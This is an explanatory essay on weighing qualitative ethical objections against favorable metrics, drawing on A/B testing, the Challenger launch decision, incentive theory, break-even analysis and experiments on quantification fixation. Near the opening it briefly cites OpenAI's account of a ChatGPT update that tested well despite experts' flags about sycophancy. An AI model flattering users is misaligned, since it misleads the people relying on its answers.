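# How organizations weigh qualitative ethical objections against favorable outcome metrics

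## Objections, metrics and the decision to go ahead

Companies, universities, hospitals and regulators often have to decide whether to release a product, run a study or approve a drug when the metrics are favorable but someone objects on ethical grounds. The objector may be an employee, an outside expert or a member of the public. Their objection is qualitative, meaning that it rests on judgment, principle or experience rather than on a measured result.

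In these decisions, someone usually has to weigh a favorable number, such as a rise in sales or a fall in blood pressure, against an objection with no number attached, and choose before a deadline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar choice about whether to withhold a ChatGPT update that had tested well "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Either side can be wrong, since objectors are sometimes mistaken and a good number sometimes measures the wrong thing.

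### Harm and principle

Suppose a bank adds a screen to its savings app that shows customers how much other people their age have saved. Deposits rise by 4 percent. An employee who answers customer calls argues that some people will move their rent money into savings and overdraw their accounts a month later. This is a harm objection, one that predicts harm the available metrics do not show. Later evidence can prove the employee right or wrong, and here the bank already has that evidence in its overdraft records.

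Suppose a hospital uses twenty years of patients' letters, without asking the patients, to train a program that drafts replies to patients. The drafts are good and no private detail leaks. A nurse objects that people wrote those letters to their doctors in confidence, and that the hospital has no right to use them for anything else. This is an objection of principle, meaning that the nurse considers the act wrong whatever its results.

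In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Gary Comstock makes much the same distinction between "extrinsic" objections, which concern the harm that genetically modified crops might do, and "intrinsic" ones, which hold that making such crops is wrong in itself. He rejects all the intrinsic objections. He finds some merit in the extrinsic ones, but not enough to justify giving up the crops.

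The distinction matters because better measurement can settle an objection about harm but not one of principle. A year of overdraft records would largely settle the dispute at the bank, but a year of good results at the hospital would not answer the nurse's objection, because she never predicted bad results. She might still drop it if she learned that the patients had signed a form allowing this use, but that fact concerns what they agreed to, not how well the program performs. Many objections mix harm and principle, and a manager who answers only the measurable part may wrongly think the matter is closed.

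### Outcome metrics and proxies

An outcome metric is a number used to judge whether a product, study or treatment succeeded. A few metrics come close to what matters, as when a trial measures survival by counting deaths. Most are proxies, used because they are easier or quicker to measure than what people care about. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the everyday examples of using clicks to measure what people like on a website and test scores to identify good teachers.

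The gap between a proxy and the goal can be hard to see from the data alone. Thomas and Uminsky retell a case in which researchers looked in medical records for signs that a patient would later have a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, though none makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records captured strokes only through billing codes, which appear only when a person goes to a doctor, gets the right tests and receives the diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

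Proxies also become less reliable when people are under pressure to improve them. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances, and others put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey, 69 percent of patients said they had been.

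### How an A/B test works

The bank's figure of 4 percent would most likely come from an A/B test. The bank first chooses a metric, here deposits per customer. A computer then randomly assigns each customer to the old screen (version A) or the new one (version B) for the whole test. The app logs what customers do, and an analyst averages the deposits within each group and subtracts one average from the other.

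Because each person's screen was chosen at random, the two groups should be alike in income, age and everything else, apart from small accidental differences. If deposits differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the screen is the cause. Analysts usually accept a difference as real when two identical versions would show one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, calls controlled experiments the best scientific way to establish cause, and the claim is hard to dispute for questions that suit the method. With enough users, a test can detect changes of a fraction of a percent that nobody would notice otherwise. It can also reveal unexpected side effects, such as a rise in crashes. But it measures a short-run, average effect on recorded behavior, and an objection about harm often concerns something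 else.

### What an A/B test misses

The best-known gap in outcome metrics is that they can miss slow effects. Kohavi and his coauthors advise companies to judge a test by a proxy, a metric they can measure during the test and believe drives their long-term goals. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a conference paper that shares the textbook's title, describes how badly such metrics can mislead. A bug in a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Microsoft's executives were tracking long-term versions of both numbers as company goals.

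*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most experiments lasted two weeks or less. The experts largely agreed that an effect measured in a short test seldom changes sign later. At Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 percent of 200 tests.

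The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce, because long experiments are costly and companies reserve them for their biggest changes. These comparisons also test only whether an early business metric predicts a later one. A harm that neither metric measures could grow for years without the measured effect changing sign.

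An average improvement can also hide harm to some people. Suppose that 60 percent of customers avoid an overdraft with the old screen and 62 percent do with the new one. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows why the test still can't be used to determine how many people the change hurt. Nobody sees both screens under the same conditions, so nobody knows what any one customer would have done with the other screen. The data only give a range. If *a* is the share who do well with the old screen and *b* is the share who do well with the new one, the share harmed is between max(0, *a* − *b*) and min(*a*, 1 − *b*).

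For the bank, the share of customers harmed lies between 0 and 38 percent. At the low end, the new screen would have hurt nobody and helped 2 percent. At the high end, it would have pushed 38 percent of customers into overdraft and rescued 40 percent. The test results would look the same in either case, though both extremes are unlikely. Analysts can narrow the range by using customer information, such as income, to compute the bounds for each group, but Kallus proves that this gives an exact figure only in special cases. The problem has practical consequences for online platforms. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) notes that average effects there are often small, so many users could be worse off even when the average result is positive.

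Rare, severe harm is hard to see for a different reason: a test may include too few cases to reveal it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. These figures count people in apparent distress from any cause, not people harmed by the product, but they show the scale of the problem. In a test with 10,000 users per version, 0.07 percent is seven people. A version that raised the number by half would add three or four, an increase that chance could easily produce. Among 100 million users, the same increase would be 35,000 people. Detection adds errors too, since a system that looks for something so rare will also flag many people who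 are fine.

Some of the people affected never appear in the data. The standard analysis assumes that each user responds only to the version they received. *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of the research literature, describes work at LinkedIn that found that the version one user received could affect other users, and proposed a statistical correction. Corrections of this kind don't account for people who don't use the product, such as the landlord who doesn't get the rent.

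A log of clicks and deposits does not show whether users would have agreed to the change or to the experiment. Objections about lack of consent are usually matters of principle, and running the test for longer does not address them.

### Surrogate endpoints and review boards

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a proxy used in a clinical trial, such as a laboratory value or a scan, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives blood pressure as an example. Many trials have shown that lowering it reduces strokes, so the maker of a new drug can measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes to happen. Between 2010 and 2012, the agency approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of surrogate endpoints.

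An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Many countries call it a research ethics committee. According to the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) and Protection of Human Subjects in Clinical Trials*, an IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and its purpose is to protect participants' rights and welfare.

### Four ways to treat an objection

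A decision-maker who hears a qualitative objection can turn it into a number, treat it as a limit on what the organization may do, weigh it by judgment, or set it aside for lack of evidence, and each of these approaches has serious defenders.

To turn an objection into a number, an organization has to find something countable that would change if the objector were right. The bank would add overdrafts to its test and decide beforehand how large an increase it would accept. The hard part is choosing what to count. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue that a metric for an ethical value such as fairness needs its own justification, and that reporting every available metric does not avoid the choice. Objections of principle tend to change meaning when they are turned into numbers. The hospital could count patient complaints, but the nurse's objection would still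 hold if nobody complained.

An organization that treats an ethical objection as a limit does not let gains elsewhere outweigh it. The project waits until someone resolves the concern, which a software company would call launch-blocking. An institutional review board (IRB) imposes a limit when it refuses a study. Limits suit objections of principle, though organizations also set them on harms they consider too grave to trade against any benefit.

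Judgment means weighing the metrics against the objection and deciding without a formula. It is more common than talk of "data-driven" companies suggests. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that launch decisions often depend on costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining several metrics with qualitative accounts and involving the people a system will affect most. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can choose metrics in advance for unforeseen experiences.

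The case for setting an objection aside starts from how often confident people are wrong. The textbook by Kohavi and colleagues ranks expert opinion as the lowest form of evidence, beside anecdotes, and randomized experiments near the top. It opens with a Bing employee's idea for longer advertisement headlines, which went untried for more than six months because nobody thought much of it. When a developer finally tested it, revenue rose by 12 percent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. At Microsoft, only about a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve. But these results concern guesses about what will raise a metric. They are only indirect evidence of how well people foresee harm, and no evidence on questions of principle. The nurse's objection never depended on data, so a lack of data is not a reason to dismiss it.

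### Burden of proof

When the evidence is incomplete, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof, that is, which side must produce evidence before the decision goes its way. This rule may be stated or unstated. In drug approval, the company has to show that its product works and is safe. A researcher has to satisfy the IRB before involving any human subjects. An A/B test tends to put the burden on whoever claims harm. It starts from the assumption that the two versions do not differ, so a harm too small or too rare for the test to detect is easily mistaken for no harm.

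The burden of proof can also shift without anyone announcing it. On January 27, 1986, the night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch because they feared that the rubber rings sealing the rocket joints would stiffen in the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53. The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that someone on the call asked him to quantify his concerns, and that he could not. He had seen far more soot behind the seals after the 53-degree launch than after a warmer one, but a launch at 75 degrees had also leaked, and no earlier leak had destroyed a shuttle.

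Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. Before other launches, the company had always had to show that its rockets were ready. On the night of the decision, its vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the reversal until days later. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, saw his questions as ordinary probing of a contractor's reasoning.

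Brian Russell, who was also on the Thiokol side of the call, says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that the engineers could show a large increase in risk but could not possibly show that the seals would fail. NASA could not have proved the launch perfectly safe either, so a rule about who carries the burden of proof also has to state how much evidence is enough.

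## Why measured results tend to outweigh objections, and when they should

NASA had its own measurements on the night before the Challenger launch, but they came from a test device simpler than the joint that failed. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the rubber ring had sealed quickly enough in two tests at 30 degrees Fahrenheit. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked whether the ring had been in an actual joint. It had not, because the tests used a full-size ring and groove in a scaled device. The forecast was for 26 degrees, colder than in either test.

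Besides the soot from earlier flights, Boisjoly had an argument about how rubber behaves in the cold. He compared cold rubber to a brick shoved into a crack in place of a sponge. According to his later account on the Online Ethics Center website, NASA asked him for numbers several times. NASA was asking for data on how well the rings sprang back, which he and a colleague had been trying to get since October.

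Thiokol first recommended against launching with the rings below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled, but added that he would not recommend launching over the company's objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by keeping to its recommendation. Instead, its managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then returned to the call, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching.

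Before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof was reversed. Engineers had to show that launching was unsafe, so inconclusive data counted in favor of launching. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of the joints held even in the cold.

Mulloy also had a reasonable complaint. Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and he thought the rule might ground the shuttle until April. But those flights were weaker evidence than they seemed, because NASA had placed a formal restriction on launches after seal damage in 1985, and Mulloy had waived it six times in a row. Besides the problem with the burden of proof, four senior officials testified that they never heard about Thiokol's objections, and the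 launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature problem.

This was a safety objection. Everyone on the call wanted the seals to hold, and they disagreed only about whether the seals would. The case is therefore useful for understanding objections about harm, but much less so for objections of principle. It is also famous because the engineers were right, whereas few people study the launches that went well after somebody had worried.

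The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Such pressure is common in organizations that reward one result more than others, and economists have worked out some of its effects.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not cover.

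A simple version of the model shows why the critics might be right. Let *m* be the hours a teacher spends on tested material and *u* the hours spent on everything else. The school pays a fixed wage *w* plus a bonus *b* for each hour's worth of improvement in the scores. Work also has a personal cost *C*, which depends only on the total number of hours. Leaving luck aside, the teacher's net gain is

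*w* + *bm* − *C*(*m* + *u*)

Moving an hour from *u* to *m* adds *b* to the teacher's pay and takes no extra effort. So with any bonus, however small, a teacher who cares only about pay and effort will set *u* to zero. Without a bonus, the teacher has no reason to favor the tests and is willing to divide the time as the school asks, for as many hours as the job is pleasant enough to do without extra pay.

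Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage works eight hours a day, spending *m* hours on tested material and *u* hours on untested material. Suppose also that students benefit by √(*mu*), so each kind of teaching is useless without the other. Four hours of each produces a benefit of 4. A bonus for test scores might stretch the day to ten hours, all spent on tested material, in which case scores would rise but the benefit would fall to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result, using the example of a home-remodeling contractor. If the part of the job that nobody can measure is essential, and both parts compete for the same attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

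Most jobs are less extreme, and a small bonus may be better than none. When nobody can measure the second task, but the employee still does some of it, the best bonus is

*b* = (*B*ₘ − *B*ᵤ*C*ₘᵤ/*C*ᵤᵤ) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*ₘₘ − *C*ₘᵤ²/*C*ᵤᵤ))

*B*ₘ and *B*ᵤ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*ₘᵤ is how much more burdensome one task becomes as the employee does more of the other, while *C*ₘₘ and *C*ᵤᵤ are how much more burdensome each task becomes as the employee does more of it. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (a large *σ*²) and the employee dislikes risk (a large *r*).

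The numerator matters more here. With a noise-free measure, *B*ₘ equal to 1 and *C*ₘᵤ equal to half of *C*ᵤᵤ, the best bonus is 1 if the unmeasured task is worth nothing, ½ if it is worth as much as the measured task, and zero if it is worth twice as much. When the two tasks help each other, *C*ₘᵤ is negative and the bonus should go up. Strong rewards for a metric therefore make sense when the metric leaves out little of value, or when work on it also advances everything else.

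The bank from the previous section fits the model easily. A manager who earns a bonus on deposits has little reason to spend a week going through overdraft records, even if nobody intends to hide anything. At the launch meeting, there is a chart showing the rise in deposits, but the only evidence for the overdraft worry is one employee's recollection of some phone calls. The model is better at explaining this imbalance in the evidence than at explaining why a manager who has heard a good objection would dismiss it, because it covers where people put their effort but not how they weigh what they hear.

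The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from pay and employment. Owners of fast-food franchises kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives based on sales or profit. That fits the theory, since a manager on commission might neglect the long-term value of a store someone else owns. Other explanations could fit too.

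Their other remedy is to split the work. One employee gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest on something closer to a fixed wage. The bank could pay its growth team for deposits and pay someone else a flat salary to look for harm, and that person would read the overdraft records. But the launch is a single decision, and separating the jobs only moves the conflict up to whoever makes it. If that person's bonus also depends on deposits, paying the reviewer a flat salary won't help much.

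### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Rewards can also make the metric less reliable. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart originally argued, in a 1975 article on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials rely on it to control something.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a social statistic is used to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but lose their value once the scores become the goal.

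This differs from the multitask model, in which a teacher who drops creative writing to drill arithmetic may still produce accurate arithmetic scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students to improve a performance rating, so those scores no longer measured even arithmetic. A company can face both problems at once if its staff neglect whatever the metric omits and also find ways to raise the metric that benefit nobody.

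Neither law specifies how much a measure degrades when it becomes a target. Some targets keep working tolerably well for years, and a favorable metric isn't worthless just because somebody wanted it to be favorable. An objector who invokes Goodhart's law has a much stronger case after explaining how the particular metric could have risen without the product getting better. The bank employee can point out that rent money counts as a deposit until the rent is due.

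### Why officials under suspicion prefer numbers

The historian Theodore Porter offered a political explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that a field's strict quantitative rules are more often a sign of weakness than of maturity, as Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024) explains. Professionals who are widely trusted look at the numbers and then use their own judgment, while those who expect outsiders to challenge them need a method that seems to leave no room for personal preference.

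Porter's final chapter gives an example of the first kind. High-energy physicists work with extremely precise data, yet they rely heavily on their detailed opinions of one another when deciding which results to believe, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*. They can do this because few outsiders can second-guess them. Accountants and public engineers did not have that standing, and departing from the rules was riskier for them.

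Product managers, like accountants, usually have to justify their decisions to people who weren't in the room. A manager who delays a launch because an experienced colleague was uneasy will have to explain the lost revenue, while one who launches after a good A/B test can show them the test. If harm turns up later, "there was no data" is an easier defense than "I trusted her judgment" would have been after a pointless delay. This gives numbers an advantage separate from any cognitive bias toward them, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

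Porter thinks rules do more than protect timid officials. In Triple Canopy's interview *the greatest number*, he points out that people who decide by personal judgment may favor those whose suffering is close to them, which is especially bad for anyone others see as different. He also thinks rules can leave some room for professional discretion. His point about favoritism applies to objections as well, because a manager who acts on trusted colleagues' misgivings will hear mostly from the kinds of people who tend to gain that trust.

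### Break-even analysis

This explains why measured results tend to outweigh objections, but not whether they should. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks organizations should quantify as much as they can. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he argues that a regulator who spends $5 million and no more to protect something has put a limit on its price, even if no one writes that limit down. Writing it down lets other people check it and makes it harder to be strict about one danger and careless about a similar one.

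When a value is missing, he recommends break-even analysis. The analyst calculates the gap between the priced benefits and costs, then asks how large the missing value would have to be to close it. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) gives the example of a project with $60 million in benefits and $55 million in quantifiable costs. An unpriced harm worth more than the $5 million difference would make the project's costs exceed its benefits.

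Sunstein's best example concerns wheelchair access to public toilets. The US Justice Department wanted to require more space in single-user toilet rooms. For rooms whose doors swing outward, the costs exceeded the measurable benefits by about $32.6 million a year. The department had no price for safety, independence or freedom from humiliation, but it estimated that people with the relevant disabilities would use the new rooms 677 million times a year. Those benefits would therefore need to be worth just under 5 cents per use to cover the gap, and hardly anyone would say that using a toilet without help is worth less than that. For rooms whose doors swing inward, which were fewer and more expensive to fix, the figure was about $2.20 per use, and the answer is less obvious.

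The same arithmetic would help the bank. If the new screen is worth $200,000 a year, and each extra overdraft costs a customer $50 in fees and trouble, 4,000 extra overdrafts would cancel the gain. With 200,000 customers, that is one for every fifty customers. The employee who takes the calls can't say how many overdrafts there will be, but may well have a view on whether one in fifty is plausible. On the Challenger call, NASA could have used break-even analysis to ask how likely seal failure would have to be before waiting for warmer weather was worth it, instead of asking Boisjoly how likely the seals were to fail.

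When even the break-even figure is hard to judge, Sunstein suggests looking for an upper or lower bound, or comparing the missing value with something that already has a price. American regulators value a statistical life at about $9 million, based on what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. Sunstein suggests this figure can serve as a ceiling for many lesser harms. Without a bound or a useful comparison, the analyst can at least state what would have to be true for the decision to be right.

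Farber (2014), another legal scholar, gives the most detailed reply in *Breaking Bad?*. He notes that agencies turn to break-even analysis only when they know too little to make an ordinary estimate, and he doubts that people who know so little can set reliable bounds. He thinks they are especially likely to dismiss rare disasters, such as terrorists using passenger jets as weapons or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown.

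A break-even test can go wrong here even when the most likely cost is small. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 90 percent chance that overdrafts will cost its customers $50,000 and a 10 percent chance that they will cost $5 million. The most likely cost is well below the $200,000 gain, but the average cost, weighted by those chances, is $545,000.

Farber is also unpersuaded by Sunstein's view that it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter as highly as a person. The $9 million value of a life comes from the extra wages workers demand for riskier jobs, whereas people value otters for tourism, for their place in an ecosystem and for their own sake. Farber likens the exercise to comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange. He adds that an official's hunch about such values should count no more than a bus driver's, and that a well-designed public survey might do better.

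Farber's objections are strongest when it is unclear whether the true value is above or below the break-even figure. They matter little in the 5-cent case, where almost any plausible value gives the same answer. Revesz (2014) raises a more practical concern in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*. He welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts effort from measuring the missing benefits. For a harm objection, it is probably best to measure what can be measured before the deadline, then use the break-even figure for what remains.

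### Values that share no scale, and limits on what may be done

At the hospital, the corresponding question would be how valuable the use of patients' letters must be to outweigh the patients' confidence. Many people would find this question odd, and several philosophers have tried to explain why.

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use a tool, admire a painting and respect a person. A price suits things meant for use, and putting one on something that calls for respect mistakes what kind of thing it is. On this view, the nurse and the hospital's managers disagree about what kind of thing the letters are, rather than how much weight to give them. The managers treat the letters as material, and the nurse thinks this is a mistake.

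Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defines incommensurability more exactly. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equal either. If two jobs were exactly equal in value, an extra $100 a year would make one of them better. But someone choosing between nursing and carpentry may find that the $100 makes no difference, which suggests that the two jobs were not equal to begin with. Raz also observes that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend.

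Sunstein agrees that human goods differ in kind, and that someone planning a last vacation with a dying spouse would be thinking about it the wrong way if they calculated its break-even point. But he replies that a price in a policy decision is a tool for making trade-offs and need not express what a thing means. People already limit what they spend on their children, their health and their own dignity without believing that these are the same sort of thing as money, and an agency with a fixed budget has to do the same.

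That reply works best where a trade-off is unavoidable, as it is when a government can't afford to make every building accessible. The hospital can avoid the trade-off by asking the patients, or by training the program on letters from those who agree. Its managers then don't have to decide what a patient's confidence is worth, though they may still have to decide how much to spend on asking.

Robert Nozick had a more direct reason for excluding some things from the calculation. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. If protecting rights were only a goal, violating one person's rights would be permissible if it prevented two similar violations elsewhere. A side constraint forbids this. Nozick's reason is that people are separate individuals, not parts of a larger being that suffers the loss and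 enjoys the gain. The person who loses gets nothing from what the others receive.

It is usually hard to decide how far such a limit extends. Almost all products expose someone to a small risk without their agreement, so a strict ban on doing so would rule out nearly all of them, including many that save lives. Nozick himself left open whether a constraint should give way to prevent a catastrophe. Sunstein allows that constraints may be right in some cases, such as torture, but says they do not help with ordinary regulation, where lives and bodily integrity are often at stake on both sides.

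Limits are most useful when they are narrow and set in advance. A rule against using patients' letters without permission is easy to follow, and it usually restricts the work little because permission is available. A rule that let any employee stop any project by calling their objection a matter of principle would soon be abandoned. Someone has to decide which objections count, and people will disagree about those decisions too.

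### Fair procedures

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin met this problem in health care. Insurers and public health services can't pay for every treatment. Reasonable people disagree about whether to favor the sickest patients, the largest number or those who would benefit most, and no accepted principle settles the matter. Daniels and Sabin concluded that the decision could still be legitimate if the procedure was fair. From the late 1990s they developed an account of what a fair procedure requires, which they called accountability for reasonableness.

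It has four conditions. The organization makes its decisions and its reasons public. Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to the problem. Those affected can challenge a decision, and the organization can revise it in light of new arguments or evidence. Someone enforces the first three conditions.

This would require the hospital to publish the plan and the case for it, let patients respond, and give them a way to appeal. The managers could argue that faster replies would help patients, but not that the project would impress the board. Patients who lost the argument would at least know why, and could reopen it if, say, a private detail later leaked.

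A fair procedure can still produce a bad decision, and the four conditions don't determine how much weight a relevant reason deserves. They also depend on some agreement about who is fair-minded, which may itself be in dispute. And they suit a health service better than a company that keeps its plans secret until launch. Daniels and Sabin can fairly answer that people who disagree about the right outcome have no neutral way to aim at it directly, and that a right of appeal makes mistakes easier to correct. But an appeal is little use when the harm is quick and permanent, as it was when Challenger was launched after an elaborate series of readiness reviews.

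A procedure also needs a standard of evidence for objections about harm, or participants will end up in the same position as Thiokol's engineers. Probability theory can provide one.

### How much a flag should count

A hypothetical company A/B tests each software update on users and also shows it to a few experts. The figures that follow are invented. Five percent of the updates are harmful. The A/B test doesn't measure the harm in question, so it looks good for 90 percent of harmful updates, as well as for 95 percent of sound ones. The experts flag 60 percent of harmful updates and 10 percent of sound ones. Out of 100,000 updates, the numbers would be as follows.

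| | Harmful | Sound | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Good test | 4,500 | 90,250 | 4.7% |
| Good test, flag | 2,700 | 9,025 | 23% |
| Good test, no flag | 1,800 | 81,225 | 2.2% |

The good test result only lowers the chance of harm from 5 percent to 4.7 percent, because harmful updates pass nearly as often as sound ones. The flag matters much more, since experts are six times as likely to flag a harmful update as a sound one. Even so, about three-quarters of the flagged updates are fine, so an executive who reviewed the experts' record might conclude that they raise false alarms, and would be right in most cases.

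Whether to delay depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *L* the loss from launching a harmful update and *D* the cost of delaying a sound one for no reason. If a delay would allow the company to find and fix the harm, delay is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *L*/*D* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

With a flag, delay is worth it if a harmful launch would cost more than about 3.3 times as much as a needless delay. Without a flag, the harmful launch would have to cost about 45 times as much. A 23 percent chance of harm doesn't prove that the update is harmful, but the decision to delay doesn't require proof. If a delay costs $100,000 and a harmful launch would cost $1 million, the company should wait when the experts object and go ahead when they don't.

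A better test would change the answer. If the company added a measure of the harm the experts had in mind, so that only 10 percent of harmful updates passed, an update that passed but was flagged would have a 3.2 percent chance of being harmful. Delaying it would then be justified only if a harmful launch were at least about 30 times as bad as a delay. A measured result should outweigh a harm objection when the test would probably have come out differently if the objector were right. The size of the improvement in some other metric matters only because waiting would delay that improvement.

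The calculation assumes that experts flag the same share of harmful updates whether or not the test looks good. They may flag a smaller share when it does, because the harmful updates that pass could be subtler ones that experts also miss, or because experts might see the good result first and dismiss their doubts. If they flagged only 30 percent of the harmful updates that passed, an update that passed but was flagged would have a 13 percent chance of being harmful, and the threshold would double to about 6.7.

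If two experts independently flagged the same problem, the chance of harm would rise to about 64 percent. If the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 23 percent. A company that wants to count objections should therefore collect them separately, before anyone has seen the metrics or heard from colleagues. It would also need to record which flags turned out to be right, since otherwise the 60 percent and 10 percent figures are guesses.

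Objections of principle don't fit in the table, since they don't depend on the chance of harm. The hospital's managers could give *L* a large value to represent the wrong done to the patients, but they would first have to decide that the patients had been wronged, and how seriously.

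## Experiments on how people weigh numbers against words

The calculation about expert flags assumed an executive who gives each piece of evidence the weight it deserves. Psychologists have tested whether people do this when part of the evidence is a number and the rest is a description. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments for *Does counting change what counts?* They preregistered all of them, recording their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting any data. The main paper covers eight experiments with 9,303 participants, and its *Supplementary Materials* cover another 13 with 13,936.

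### A choice between two engineers

In one experiment, 2,000 people taking an online survey imagined they were managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. They read that engineer A had a 95 percent chance of advancing in the company and a 70 percent chance of staying, while engineer B had an 80 percent chance of advancing and a 90 percent chance of staying.

A computer randomly chose how each participant saw this information. Some saw only numbers, some saw only phrases such as "almost certain", and the rest saw one criterion in numbers and the other in phrases. The instructions defined each phrase as a percentage, such as 95 percent for "almost certain" and 70 percent for "likely", so the phrases gave participants the same information as the numbers.

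| Form of the information | Share promoting engineer A |
|---|---|
| Both criteria in numbers | 27.9% |
| Both criteria in phrases | 32.7% |
| Only advancement in numbers | 44.2% |
| Only staying in numbers | 21.8% |

When participants saw both criteria as numbers or both in words, about three in ten promoted engineer A, and chance could explain the small difference between those two groups. When one criterion was a number and the other was in words, participants were more likely to choose whichever engineer was better on the numerical criterion, a swing of 22 percentage points. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation.

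In the other experiments, participants chose between hotels, restaurants, interns, charities and similar options, and the swing was usually between 12 and 39 percentage points. The largest swing was in a choice between two used cars. When condition was shown as a number and safety as a bar graph, 63 percent of participants chose the car in better condition over the safer one. When safety was shown as a number instead, only 24 percent did.

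The effect can also cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired a stranger to answer trivia questions and earned 5 cents for each correct answer. They saw the candidates' scores on a math game and on a game about judging angles, and the math score better predicted trivia performance. Participants who saw the angles score as a number and the math score as a graph earned 6 percent less than those who saw the reverse.

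Evidence from settings other than surveys and laboratories is more limited. The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram for people to vote on which of two charities should get $1,000. They hoped for 1,000 voters and got 236. One charity won 48 percent of the vote when its stronger score was shown as a number and 36 percent when it was shown as a graph. The difference was in the expected direction, but with so few voters it could be due to chance.

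### Why numbers have an advantage

Chang and colleagues think numbers carry more weight partly because they are easy to compare. People can readily see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but finding the gap between "almost certain" and "very good chance" takes an extra step.

To test this, the researchers gave some participants awkward numbers. All participants chose between two park projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same fractions written as 51/68 and 23/92. With the round numbers, support for the more beneficial project was 9 points higher when benefit was scored in numbers than when efficiency was. With the awkward numbers, the difference disappeared. In a repeat with different scores, it only shrank, from about 34 points to 25.

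A survey of 602 American adults also fits this explanation. People who said they were comfortable with numbers showed a larger effect than people who did not, but actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

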